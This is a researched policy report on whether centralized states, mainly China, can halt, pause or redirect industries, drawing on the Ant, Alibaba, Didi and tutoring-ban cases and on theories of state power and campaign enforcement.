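# Can centralized states halt, pause or redirect a technology industry?

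## What does it take for a state to halt, pause or redirect an industry?

All governments license industries, tax them and forbid parts of them, but in centralized states fewer people have to agree to such measures. A ruling party or royal family can order a company to stop without winning a vote in an independent legislature or defending the order before an independent court. Most recorded cases come from China, where the government has acted since 2020 against internet platforms, private tutoring, bitcoin mining and children's video gaming. Others come from Russia and the Persian Gulf monarchies. The orders are usually easy to document, but it is harder to find out whether the activity stopped.

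Much of the current interest in these cases comes from frontier AI, the training and use of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some researchers and officials fear that such models could escape human control or help people build weapons, so it matters whether a government could stop their development if it wanted to. In China the same models also bear on growth, military modernization and the Communist Party's hold on power, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. This makes it hard to guess how Beijing would use whatever power it has over their development.

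### Halting, pausing and redirecting

With a halt, the state intends to end an activity for good. China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects is an example.

A pause temporarily stops new activity, usually while officials review its safety, and often lets existing activity continue. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, barred the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users during a cybersecurity review, as DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts. The rules at the time generally allowed 45 days for such a review, or three and a half months in contested cases. Didi's review lasted more than a year, which shows that a regulator can keep a pause in place well past its stated limit.

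A state redirects an industry when it moves the industry's money, people or products toward goals the state has chosen. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), between 2017 and early 2020 China's government issued a national AI development plan, central and local authorities promoted the field, and regulators mostly left it alone. Chinese AI companies' share of the world's equity investment in AI reached 48% in 2017. That figure is weak evidence that the plan redirected investment, because the government issued the plan only in July of that year and investors may have been moving into AI anyway.

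One intervention can serve several of these purposes. In *Agility Over Stability*, a legal study of China's crackdown on its internet companies, Zhang (2022) argues that it also gave the government leverage to push those companies toward more advanced technologies.

### Deciding and carrying out

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power that people tend to conflate. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a Red Queen who can shout for a beheading and be obeyed if the victim is at hand. She is much less of a threat to subjects who stay out of her sight.

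A state can have a great deal of despotic power and little infrastructural power because the two come from different sources. Rulers gain despotic power when no court, parliament or organized class can refuse them. Infrastructural power depends on logistical techniques that no ruler can create by decree. Mann lists a division of labour among officials, written records, standard money and measures, and fast transport and communication. The Chinese emperor in theory owned the whole of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it, yet his government could coordinate society only with the help of other powerful groups. Modern democracies have great infrastructural power and little despotic power. They can deduct tax from almost every wage packet, but their leaders cannot seize a rival's property without causing a constitutional crisis.

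Mann reserved "authoritarian" for states that rank high on both despotic and infrastructural power, and he thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came near. But he argued that both regimes probably gave up some infrastructural reach in return for their despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he was right, a government's freedom to issue any order it likes may make its orders somewhat harder to carry out.

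For an industry, the distinction is between announcing a ban and enforcing it. Beijing could stop the financial-technology firm Ant from listing its shares in 2020 with one instruction, to a firm that depended on official approval. Stopping an activity that thousands of small operators carry out in rented rooms takes inspectors, registers, payment records and staff who can recognize the activity.

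### Who gives the orders in China

China's Communist Party and government form a single structure, the party-state, in which Party bodies direct the ministries. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the China analyst Matt Sheehan maps the bodies that matter for AI. He says the Party holds the real political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state organizations. Most of the cases outside AI involve the same bodies.

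| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Party centre (Xi Jinping, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's central commissions) | Sets the political direction and approves major steps |
| State Council | China's cabinet; issues major plans, including the 2017 AI plan |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning; has coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT appeared |
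| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes and regulates industry; does much of the technical work behind AI rules |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and much of AI |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Enforces antitrust law |
| Provinces, cities and counties | Carry out most orders on the ground |

The CAC is the most unusual of these. DigiChina found that it is a merged Party and state institution under the Party's Central Committee, outside the State Council's system. It does not publish its organizational structure or annual budget, and it withheld the full text of its decision against Didi on national security grounds. This is despotic power in Mann's terms, because the agency issues binding orders while escaping many of the disclosure rules that apply to an ordinary ministry.

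### Bargaining below the top

Since the late 1980s many scholars of China have described its system as "fragmented authoritarianism", rather than the smooth chain of command the table might suggest. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) sets out the idea that, below the very top, authority is split among bodies that often need one another's agreement and cannot command it. They bargain, because each can block the outcome and so each must get something. The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s widened the splits. Local governments acquired money from outside the central budget, which gave them less reason to follow instructions from above. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) describes how central policy consequently becomes more malleable as it passes through the agencies and regions that enforce it, because each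 bends it toward its own goals.

Lieberthal and Lampton acknowledged that the model has limits. It came mainly from interviews in economic agencies, where officials were haggling over investment projects, and their contributors found much less bargaining in education, personnel and the military. No institutional rule stopped the top leaders from overriding everyone else, but compliance fell when those leaders were tentative or divided. One contributor, Melanie Manion, studied a policy on retiring officials and found that the middle ranks treated flexible or ambivalent instructions as no instructions at all. This suggests that officials comply with Beijing's orders when they are clear, specific and visibly backed by a united leadership, and that a vague call for "healthy development" of an industry will have very little effect.

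Xi has centralized power considerably since that research, and some observers think the model is outdated. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* instead proposes "flexible authoritarianism", in which the leadership sets broad goals and lets its agents improvise within unwritten limits. But it covers foreign policy, where agents have fewer reasons to resist than a county that depends on a polluting factory. The older model still seems to fit frontier AI, at least. Asia Society calls China's AI governance "fragmented by design" and finds that no single body both specializes in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority over all the fields they affect.

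### Enforcement by campaign

Chinese leaders' standard way of overcoming this fragmentation is campaign-style enforcement, in which they signal many agencies to act at once, intensively and for a short time. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes long periods of few inspections and weak penalties, when the regulated firms strongly influence enforcement, followed by short bursts of numerous inspections and tough penalties under central supervision. According to the chapter, Western governments run campaigns too, but China's are under closer political control.

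Zhang attributes the swing from lax to harsh regulation to how information reaches the top leaders, who are generalists and leave most decisions to specialized regulators. While the leaders are promoting growth, the regulators avoid confronting fast-growing firms and pass little bad news upward. Problems build until a crisis forces the leaders to notice. Every agency then competes to show zeal, without effective court review to restrain them. Zhang developed this explanation for internet platforms, but the early handling of Covid-19 in Wuhan, where local officials suppressed doctors' warnings before the national lockdown, follows a similar course.

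Some campaigns happen without a crisis. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025) documents four nationwide campaigns against privacy violations in mobile apps, which MIIT ran with the CAC and two other agencies over four years. Campaigns had become the main way of enforcing the law in this area.

*Campaign-style enforcement* shows most clearly how a central order reaches a village. It studies Xi's anti-poverty drive in a mountainous district of south-western China that it calls County H. Before 2015, punishing an official who ignored the policy took a written report, a discussion in a committee that usually met once a month, and then a referral to the Party's disciplinary body, which gave the official plenty of time to lobby or bribe his way out. In October 2015 the county created a "battle command" under its Party secretary, made up of department heads from agriculture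 to the armed police. A deputy head of the disciplinary body was also a member, so punishment no longer had to wait. The province sent in its own officials, who could expect promotion after two good years, and its transport department gave the county 22 million yuan for roads while keeping control of the money. These arrangements built infrastructural power for one purpose. However, the households stood to gain from the policy, so they had no reason to hide from inspectors, as the owner of a banned business would.

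Researchers disagree about whether the effects of campaigns last. Feng (2019), writing on air pollution, credits campaigns with cleaner air but reports the common criticism that they use crude, uniform measures and often deliver only temporary results. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, found more lasting effects when the central government inspected repeatedly. Before Beijing began its recurring environmental inspections, economically influential firms broke more standards than other firms and faced fewer penalties. Afterwards the gap narrowed significantly, including in the periods between inspections. The study compares influential firms with others, so it does not by itself show how far total pollution fell. But it suggests that the effects usually fade because most campaigns are one-offs, which a determined government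 can change.

### Measuring what a ban achieved

Four measures make it possible to compare cases as different as tutoring and nuclear power. Formal compliance is whether firms and officials did what the order literally required, such as closing or giving up a licence. The fall in the activity is the drop in the thing itself, counted in hours taught or machines running. Displacement is the part that moved underground, abroad or into a substitute. Duration is how long the fall lasted. Formal compliance is the easiest to observe and says the least. For the rest, a simple identity helps:

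True reduction = activity before − what remains legal − what went underground − what moved abroad

In a hypothetical industry that produces 100 units a year, suppose the government bans all but 10 units.

| | Before the ban | Six months after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed activity that the ban covers | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Exempt activity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Underground | 0 | 25 | 40 |
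| Moved abroad | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| True reduction | – | 50 | 30 |

The ban removed half the activity at first and less than a third later. An inspector who counted only licensed firms would find none at either date and wrongly report complete success.

How to count the units abroad depends on what the government wanted. If it wanted to save electricity at home, they don't count against the ban, and the reduction after six months is 65. If it feared a harm that crosses borders, moving the activity abroad achieved nothing. The calculation also assumes that the industry would have stayed at 100 without the ban. If it would have grown to 120 by the third year, the ban prevented 50 units in that year, even though the total fell by only 30. The identity has no term for substitutes. They need separate treatment because a firm that switches to a similar product has obeyed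 the order but may still be doing what the government disliked.

The underground figure is the least reliable number in any real case, because operators hide their activity and the officials who report on a ban often have careers that depend on its success. *Campaign-style enforcement* notes that officials on temporary postings in County H had a motive to falsify their achievements to win promotion. Independent traces such as prices, power use or foreign sales records are therefore better evidence than an official count of closures.

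## How did Beijing bring its platform companies under control?

Platform companies run apps or sites that connect many users and sellers. By 2019 five of the world's ten largest internet firms by market value were Chinese, and the government had helped them grow by blocking foreign rivals and enforcing few rules on competition or privacy. But between late 2020 and mid-2022 the government acted against almost all of the large Chinese platforms. Most of what outsiders know about its methods comes from the cases of Ant, Alibaba and Didi.

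### Ant Group's share listing

Ant Group, which Alibaba spun off in 2014, ran the payment app Alipay and had built large lending and investment businesses around it. By calling itself a technology company, it avoided many of the restrictions on banks. In the autumn of 2020 it was about to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong and raise roughly $37 billion, which would have been the largest initial public offering in the world to date.

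Financial regulators disagreed about Ant. The China Securities Regulatory Commission, which oversees the stock market, wanted to lift investor confidence and approved the listing in two months. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, worried about the risks of Ant's lending. In September it issued rules that would bring firms like Ant under its supervision as financial holding companies. On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of both Alibaba and Ant, publicly said China's financial regulation was unsuited to internet finance. The dispute went up to Xi Jinping, who reportedly ordered the suspension of the listing himself.

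The formal steps took two days. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators jointly summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives, according to China Daily's *Ant Group's IPO suspended*, and officials introduced draft limits on online microlending. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange stopped the listing, 48 hours before trading was due to start. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the summons and a changed regulatory environment, and concluded that Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing or disclosure. The decision relied on one article of the trial rules for the exchange's STAR technology board and one article of the exchange's review rules. The regulators had therefore created the change of circumstances that justified the suspension. When Ant refunded its investors, the exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by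 Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) described the end of the offering as a decision by the company and its underwriters.

Control over listings is powerful because the state can withhold permission without proving that a company broke the law. Regulators then spent more than two years restructuring Ant. The company had to sell half of its lending business to state companies and could keep only 35% of its credit-scoring business, according to a contributor to a DigiChina (2023) forum. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, wrote in The Wire China that Ma's share of the votes fell from over 50% to 6%. In July 2023 the authorities closed the case with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), Fortune (2023) reported. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a valuation 75% below that of its abandoned listing (Murdoch and Zhu, 2023, *Alibaba and Tencent buoyed by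 hope of end to tech crackdown*).

### Alibaba's antitrust fine

For years, Alibaba had told merchants to choose between its shopping sites and those of its competitors, a practice known as "forced exclusivity". Its rival JD.com complained to regulators in 2015 and sued in 2017. Little happened until 24 December 2020, when SAMR, the antitrust enforcer, carried out a dawn raid on Alibaba, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

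SAMR's 24-page decision, published on 10 April 2021, set out why Alibaba was dominant. TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021) reports SAMR's finding that Alibaba earned more than 70% of the combined e-commerce service revenue of China's ten largest retail platforms. SAMR relied on Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids dominant firms to restrict their trading partners without good reason. It fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), which was 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China of 455.7 billion yuan, according to Mondaq's *Alibaba fined 18.2 billion yuan for monopoly*. The law allowed a fine of up to 10% (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021), or about 45.6 billion yuan.

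Alibaba had 60 days to appeal but accepted the fine almost at once, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021). Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba* reports that the company's executives said neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would materially affect the e-commerce business.

SAMR also sent Alibaba an "administrative guidance letter" with demands that went well beyond the conduct it had investigated. In the letter, translated in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, SAMR first told the company to check all of its conduct against the Anti-Monopoly Law. Alibaba also had to confirm its compliance for three years, which gave SAMR a continuing hold over the company without a second investigation.

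### Didi's data review

The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. A few weeks earlier, China's internet regulator, the CAC, had reportedly urged it to examine its data security before listing. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company and stopped it from registering new users. Chinese app stores removed 26 of Didi's apps that month, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fines Didi Global US$1.2 billion*.

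A regulator can get an app removed from stores quickly because only a few store operators need to cooperate. Existing customers can keep using the service, but the company can no longer replace those who leave. Didi lost $38 billion in market value within a month, and in June 2022 it withdrew from the New York exchange.

On 21 July 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. An official statement, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022), listed 16 violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, including facial-recognition data and precise locations. The CAC also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" with its regulators, but did not mention the company's New York listing.

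Lawyers found several problems with the ruling. Mingli Shi, in DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), points out that the case began as a cybersecurity review, but the CAC calculated the fine under the Personal Information Protection Law. That law allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover, far more than the cybersecurity laws do. It also gives the CAC only a coordinating role and leaves enforcement to ministries under the State Council, yet the CAC alone signed the decision. The fine came to more than 4% of Didi's annual revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). That was over four-fifths of the legal maximum, compared with two-fifths for Alibaba's earlier fine.

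Shi and Creemers also object that the CAC applied the law retroactively. The privacy law took effect in November 2021, but the CAC counted conduct going back to June 2015. The CAC maintained that the violations had continued after the law took effect, which could justify some penalty. But it never explained how it calculated the fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was for the earlier conduct. Didi resumed adding customers in January 2023, 18 months after the CAC had stopped it.

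### Small stakes with large rights

The state has also taken small stakes, known as "golden shares", in the Chinese subsidiaries of platform companies. These stakes are usually 1% and outlast fines and reviews. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state bodies to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

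The best-documented example is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2021 three state groups, one of them connected to the CAC, paid a nominal 2 million yuan for 1% of its main Chinese unit, which holds the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The stake let them name one of the unit's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, a former CAC official. The Irish Times found from company documents that the other two directors could outvote Wu on some business questions but not on content. The company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss its chief censor, and he could chair its content safety committee or choose who did.

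Angela Xiao Wu, whose work the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) summarizes, argues that many platforms accepted golden shares and gave up some decision-making power in exchange for streams of news data, which they needed for their business. Accounts differ on how much control the shares give the government. ByteDance said that the unit had no say in its global operations. When a CAC fund bought into an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023, people involved said the aim was to control content on a video site and a web browser. But the legal scholar Angela Zhang, speaking to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, said that the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina also let the government veto important corporate decisions.

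### Why the regulators behaved so differently

SAMR gave reasons and stopped well short of the maximum fine. The CAC acted within days and explained little, and the financial regulators approved a listing and then reversed themselves. One explanation for these differences is a reorganization in March 2018, in which the leadership merged agencies and tied some of them more closely to the Party. The reorganization concentrated authority within particular fields rather than creating a single regulator for the internet. Political scientists call this "domain-specific centralization".

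In this argument, centralization is measured by how many agencies can block a decision, how freely the lead agency can decide, and how closely the Party and government sides have merged.

| Field | Agencies able to block a decision | Lead agency after 2018 | Conduct in the main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Four before 2018, three after | Central bank, stronger than before but still sharing power | Ant: late and abrupt reversal |
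| Antitrust | Three before, one after | SAMR, whose antitrust bureau sits inside a larger ministry under the State Council | Alibaba: published reasoning, moderate fine |
| Data security | Several before, one after | CAC, directly under the Party's Central Committee | Didi: fast, severe, mostly unexplained |

On this view, Ant's listing collapsed at the last moment because the securities regulator and the central bank had never settled their disagreement. SAMR could act alone, but its antitrust staff had to work under leaders from an agency used to following procedure. The CAC answered to a Party commission that Xi chaired, so no other agency could slow it down or make it explain itself.

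By contrast, authority over the working conditions of couriers and drivers stayed fragmented. The government banned the "9-9-6" schedule (nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week) and promised delivery workers better protection, but little meaningful enforcement followed. This is the best evidence that a signal from the top was not enough. However, labour rules would be harder to enforce no matter how authority was divided, because the workforce is huge and scattered.

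Three cases in three fields are also too few to separate the effect of the agencies' structure from that of the companies' behaviour. In comments for ChinaFile, the China technology analyst Graham Webster described the measures against Ant and Didi as seemingly punitive, aimed at companies that appeared to question or defy central authority. Alibaba, by contrast, gave in quickly. The CAC may have treated Didi harshly because Didi had ignored its advice, and a less centralized agency might have done the same.

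The reorganization also doesn't explain the timing very well, although Ruihan Huang told ChinaFile it was no coincidence that the restrictions came two years after SAMR's creation. JD.com's complaint was already three years old when SAMR was founded, and SAMR waited until December 2020 to announce an investigation, after the leadership's annual economic conference had called for stronger antitrust enforcement. The reorganization gave SAMR the means to act, but the agency apparently still needed a signal from the leadership.

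### Zhang's account of the swing

Zhang's model, in which bad news reaches the top leaders late, tries to explain the timing. She names five features of Chinese regulation, whose initials spell HAPPY. The decision process is *hierarchical*, and this drives the other four: the top leaders are *adaptable*, the regulators are *parochial*, the firms are *pliant*, and members of the public must *yelp* to be heard.

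Companies and the public both add to the delay. According to Zhang, technology firms lobbied the top leaders and exploited gaps between agencies while policy was lenient. Once policy tightened, they aligned their business plans with the new agenda to protect themselves. Censorship muted complaints from users, merchants and drivers, so the leaders lost an early warning. Zhang traces this volatile style to the Party's years of guerrilla warfare and expects it to persist. She thinks the concentration of power under Xi may have widened the policy swings.

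The five years between JD.com's complaint and the raid on Alibaba fit this account, but the leaders probably knew more than the model implies. Creemers told the DigiChina forum that officials began drafting the two main data laws in 2018, and that in 2019 the State Council published an agenda for platforms containing many of the later measures. The collapse of online peer-to-peer lending had already cost investors, many of them ordinary people, about 800 billion yuan. Beijing seems to have known a good deal about the problems while it still put growth ahead of fixing them. If so, the policy swing Zhang describes still occurred, but missing information explains less of it.

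Zhang's account is partly compatible with the one based on agency mergers. Mergers can explain why an agency acts effectively once it has permission, and Zhang explains why permission comes late and then all at once. The two accounts differ on what to expect from a strong regulator when the leaders want growth again. SAMR's antitrust division had gained a higher rank and 25% more staff by 2022. Yet by early 2023, as Beijing eased its campaign, the division had signalled that it would enforce the rules leniently, according to an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China in the same DigiChina forum. This favours Zhang's account, because enforcement still followed the political mood even after the division had become stronger.

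### What the campaign cost

Estimates of the market value that Chinese technology companies lost range from just over $1 trillion to about $2 trillion, mainly because they cover different companies and dates. Reuters, in ThePrint's *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes over $1 trillion off Chinese tech giants*, estimated that the Hong Kong-listed shares of Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com lost $1.1 trillion between November 2020 and July 2023. Fortune (2022) reported a loss of $1.6 trillion for all members of the Hang Seng Tech Index, a broader group of technology shares in Hong Kong, from the index's peak in February 2021 to February 2022. A month later, the index's members had lost $2.1 trillion since the peak, according to The Citizen, with Tencent and Alibaba accounting for more than half.

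The larger figures probably overstate the campaign's effect. They start from a peak three months after regulators stopped Ant's listing, when investors were evidently not yet very worried. The Citizen also mentions a slowing economy and the risk that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies. But some of the damage lasted. In September 2024 Alibaba was still worth over $600 billion less than before the campaign, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why China Tech Isn't Rebounding After Government Crackdown Ended* (2024).

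Share prices are a poor measure of whether new companies still wanted to enter these markets. Rong, Sokol and colleagues studied this in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, treating the antitrust guidelines for platforms, which took effect on 7 February 2021, as a sudden shock. They compared 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a business or a major investment with 127 others, over the year before and the year after. Their data covered 19,196 new companies and 16,984 venture investments. They left out industries that the state had long promoted, and also the six platforms' own investments, because the guidelines restricted those investments directly.

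Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other industries from the change in the platform industries. This removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general downturn.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, platform industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
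| New start-ups, platform industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New start-ups, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

Before adjustment, the gap was 1.69 fewer investments and 1.10 fewer start-ups per industry each month. After adjusting for fixed differences between industries and months, Rong and colleagues report that investment was 26.73% lower and start-up entry 18.72% lower than they would otherwise have been. They took these percentages directly from the regression's logarithmic coefficients, and an exact conversion gives about 23% and 17%. The two groups had moved in parallel before the guidelines. When they assigned industries to the "platform" group at random 500 times, the average effect was close to zero.

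The result is solid evidence that investment in platform industries fell behind, but weaker evidence of the cause. Investment in them barely declined, and most of the gap comes from a boom in other industries. If investors moved money from one group to the other, the method counts each move twice, as a loss for platform industries and a gain for the rest. The 41 industries also include school tutoring, video games, ride-hailing and financial services, which all faced other government orders that year. Random reassignment cannot rule out that those orders caused part of the gap, because randomly chosen industries would not have faced the same orders. It is therefore better to read the estimates as the effect of the whole campaign than of the antitrust guidelines alone.

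Even on that reading, the outcome fits poorly with the policy's aim of opening up markets. Rong and colleagues suggest that founders and investors feared their companies would be treated like the large platforms if they grew. The platforms also cut back on investment and hiring. ByteDance dissolved its strategic investment department in January 2022, a month after Tencent had cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3%. New hiring at the leading ride-hailing, e-commerce, gaming and social media companies was 50% lower in December 2021 than a year earlier, according to an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group writing for the DigiChina forum.

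### "Rectification" or crackdown?

Creemers calls these events a "rectification" rather than the usual "tech crackdown". He means a permanent tightening of the rules for an industry that the government considered too important to leave alone. He argues that the campaign did not target technology as a whole, because makers of robots, semiconductors, corporate software and biotechnology were almost untouched, and venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. Beijing also wanted to keep the platforms, whose importance official documents kept stressing. He makes one exception, for online tutoring, which the state nearly wiped out.

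The three cases mostly support Creemers. Ant still lends, Alibaba still sells and Didi is open to new passengers, all under closer supervision. The only outright halt was to a share listing. Creemers is also right that several agencies with their own agendas were involved, which makes a single master plan unlikely. But his argument is about what Beijing intended, and start-ups stayed away from platform industries whatever the intention. The government also seems to have been unsure what it wanted beyond ending a list of specific abuses. The Trivium analyst noted that it had never decided how to contain the "disorderly expansion of capital", the slogan that came to represent the whole campaign. In January 2023 a professor invited to address China's legislature recommended defining the phrase much more narrowly and regulating platforms more lightly.

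## What happened when China banned for-profit tutoring?

Beijing went further with private tutoring than it had with Ant, Alibaba or Didi. It ordered companies that taught school subjects to children to become non-profit or stop. In 2018 families spent 330.4 billion yuan on extracurricular classes for primary and middle school pupils, according to Sixth Tone's *Why Time's Up for China's 'Shadow Education' Industry* (2021), and average spending per pupil had doubled in two years. Before the ban the industry was worth about $100 billion and its three largest companies employed more than 170,000 people, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024).

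The government had been trying to lighten pupils' workload since 1988. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of earlier policies partly to their vagueness, which made them hard to monitor. The 2021 policy set limits that inspectors could check.

### What the policy banned

The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the policy on 24 July 2021. It is usually called Double Reduction, meaning a reduction in both homework and tutoring. It covers grades 1 to 9, the years of compulsory schooling. Its stated aims included easing the pressure on children, holding down families' spending and reducing inequality.

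| Area | Rule for grades 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Licences | No new licences to teach school subjects; existing companies must become non-profit |
| Timetable | No classes at weekends or in holidays; weekday classes in person end by 8:30 p.m. |
| Finance | No money from stock markets or foreign investors; limits on fees paid in advance |
| Publicity | No advertising |
| Homework | None in grades 1 and 2; at most 60 minutes a day in grades 3 to 6 and 90 minutes in grades 7 to 9 |

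The Standard's *Tutoring market shakeup puts parents punters in a bind* reported a Ministry of Education spokesman's complaint that capital had "hijacked" the sector. The financial rules reflected this complaint.

Many kinds of teaching stayed legal. Non-profit providers could still teach school subjects on weekday evenings. Companies could still profit from teaching sport, art, music and practical skills such as computing. They could also still teach senior high school pupils (grades 10 to 12) for profit, although the state stopped issuing new licences for this too. In March 2025, more than 2,000 for-profit companies were still teaching these pupils, according to ministry data that Liu and colleagues cite. A maths teacher could therefore move into several legal activities, or use them as cover for banned tutoring.

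Local governments did most of the enforcing, through inspections, undercover visits, blacklists and public naming of offenders. In January 2022 the education ministry told them to look for school subjects disguised as "thinking training", household services or winter camps, and to keep accepting tip-offs from the public (China Daily's *China reiterates implementation of double reduction policy*). A later notice threatened cities and counties that were slow to act with snap inspections and public criticism (China Daily's *Doubling down on double reduction*). In Hefei, a provincial capital, officials raided 77 education businesses on a single day in June 2023. Even so, some local officials grew less vigilant after the initial shock, and in January 2024 the ministry held a national meeting to demand stronger enforcement.

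### The collapse of the registered industry

Shares in New Oriental, the largest tutoring company, fell about 70% within days (Lau, *Pivot or else*, 2021). Its rival TAL stopped teaching school subjects to grades 1 to 9 in mainland China by the end of 2021, and its revenue fell 76.8% in the following financial year. After one year, the number of registered tutoring institutions had fallen by more than 90%, according to the ministry, and all those remaining had become non-profit. In the wealthy province of Jiangsu, the number of companies fell from nearly 9,000 to 205 in two years.

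These counts show very high formal compliance, but the officials who reported them were under orders to reduce them. *Biting the hand that teaches* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses online job advertisements and company registrations, which do not depend on education officials' reports. Within four months of the ban, tutoring-related companies were advertising 89% fewer jobs, the number of companies entering the field had halved, and the number leaving had tripled.

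Covid-19 or a weak economy could also have depressed hiring in late 2021, so Huang and colleagues compared cities. Every city faced the ban, but those with more school-age children had larger tutoring markets, so the ban should have affected them more. For every additional 10,000 children, a city lost 50 more education job openings a month, gained 0.4 fewer new companies and lost 0.03 more existing ones. This is good evidence that the ban caused much of the decline, although large cities may have differed from small ones in other ways that affected hiring and businesses that autumn.

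They roughly estimate that the ban eliminated 3 million jobs nationwide in four months and reduced value-added tax revenue by at least 11 billion yuan in 18 months. The comparison between cities implies about the same number of jobs, since 50 lost openings a month for every 10,000 children comes to 3 million over four months in a country with 150 million schoolchildren. Because the data count advertised openings, the jobs estimate is a better guide to hiring than to how many people lost their work.

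Arts and sports companies shrank too, even though the policy encouraged them. They shrank partly because many entrepreneurs owned both academic and non-academic businesses. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025), Huang and colleagues' summary of their own research, says this decline roughly doubled the effect on the sector as a whole. At the end of 2022, new companies were still entering the field more slowly than before the ban.

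Neither data set includes tutors who teach in clients' homes without registering a company or advertising a job. Huang and colleagues could therefore measure the decline of the visible industry, but not whether children were having fewer lessons.

### Did children have less tutoring?

Household surveys can pick up hidden lessons, provided that parents admit to them. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions.

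Liu and colleagues surveyed 10,120 mothers online in late 2023 and asked them about each year since 2019. To measure how strictly each city enforced the policy, they counted the official documents and news articles that mentioned undercover visits, blacklists, inspections, violations or public disclosure of offenders. Their model, in simplified form, was:

Outcome for a child = a × enforcement in the city that year + child effect + year effect + other factors + error

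The child effects remove lasting differences between children, and the year effects remove nationwide changes, so *a* shows whether tutoring changed more where enforcement was stricter. Rong and colleagues' study of platform industries uses a similar method.

Researchers found that tutoring increased more in the stricter cities, mostly through individual lessons. The effect on participation was weaker in the very strictest cities, perhaps because tutors there had become hard to find. The poorest quarter of families did not buy more tutoring. Parents in these families spent more time helping with schoolwork, but their children fell in the class rankings, while rankings did not change on average.

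*When the Load Lightens*, by Ding, Lei and colleagues, uses the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey that returns to the same households every two years. It compares two groups before the ban and in 2022: junior secondary pupils (grades 7 to 9), whom the ban covered, and senior secondary pupils, whom it mostly did not.

| | Liu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Stricter cities with the most lenient, grades 1 to 9 | Grades 7 to 9 with grades 10 to 12 |
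| Share of children with tutoring | Up 2 to 6.6 percentage points | Down 2.2 points, not statistically significant |
| Weekly tutoring time | Not reported | Down almost an hour, or 67% of the average |
| Spending on tutoring | Up 18% to 62% | Down 835 yuan a year, or 40% of the average |
| Effect on children | Lower class rank in the poorest quarter | Depressive symptoms down 0.079 standard deviations |

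The improvement in mental health was small on average but broad. The share of pupils with at least mild depression fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about a seventh. Pupils from poorer families benefited more, as did those in provinces with more tutoring companies before the ban. Pupils also exercised more and missed less school. China limited homework at the same time as it banned for-profit tutoring, so the study can't show which of the two helped.

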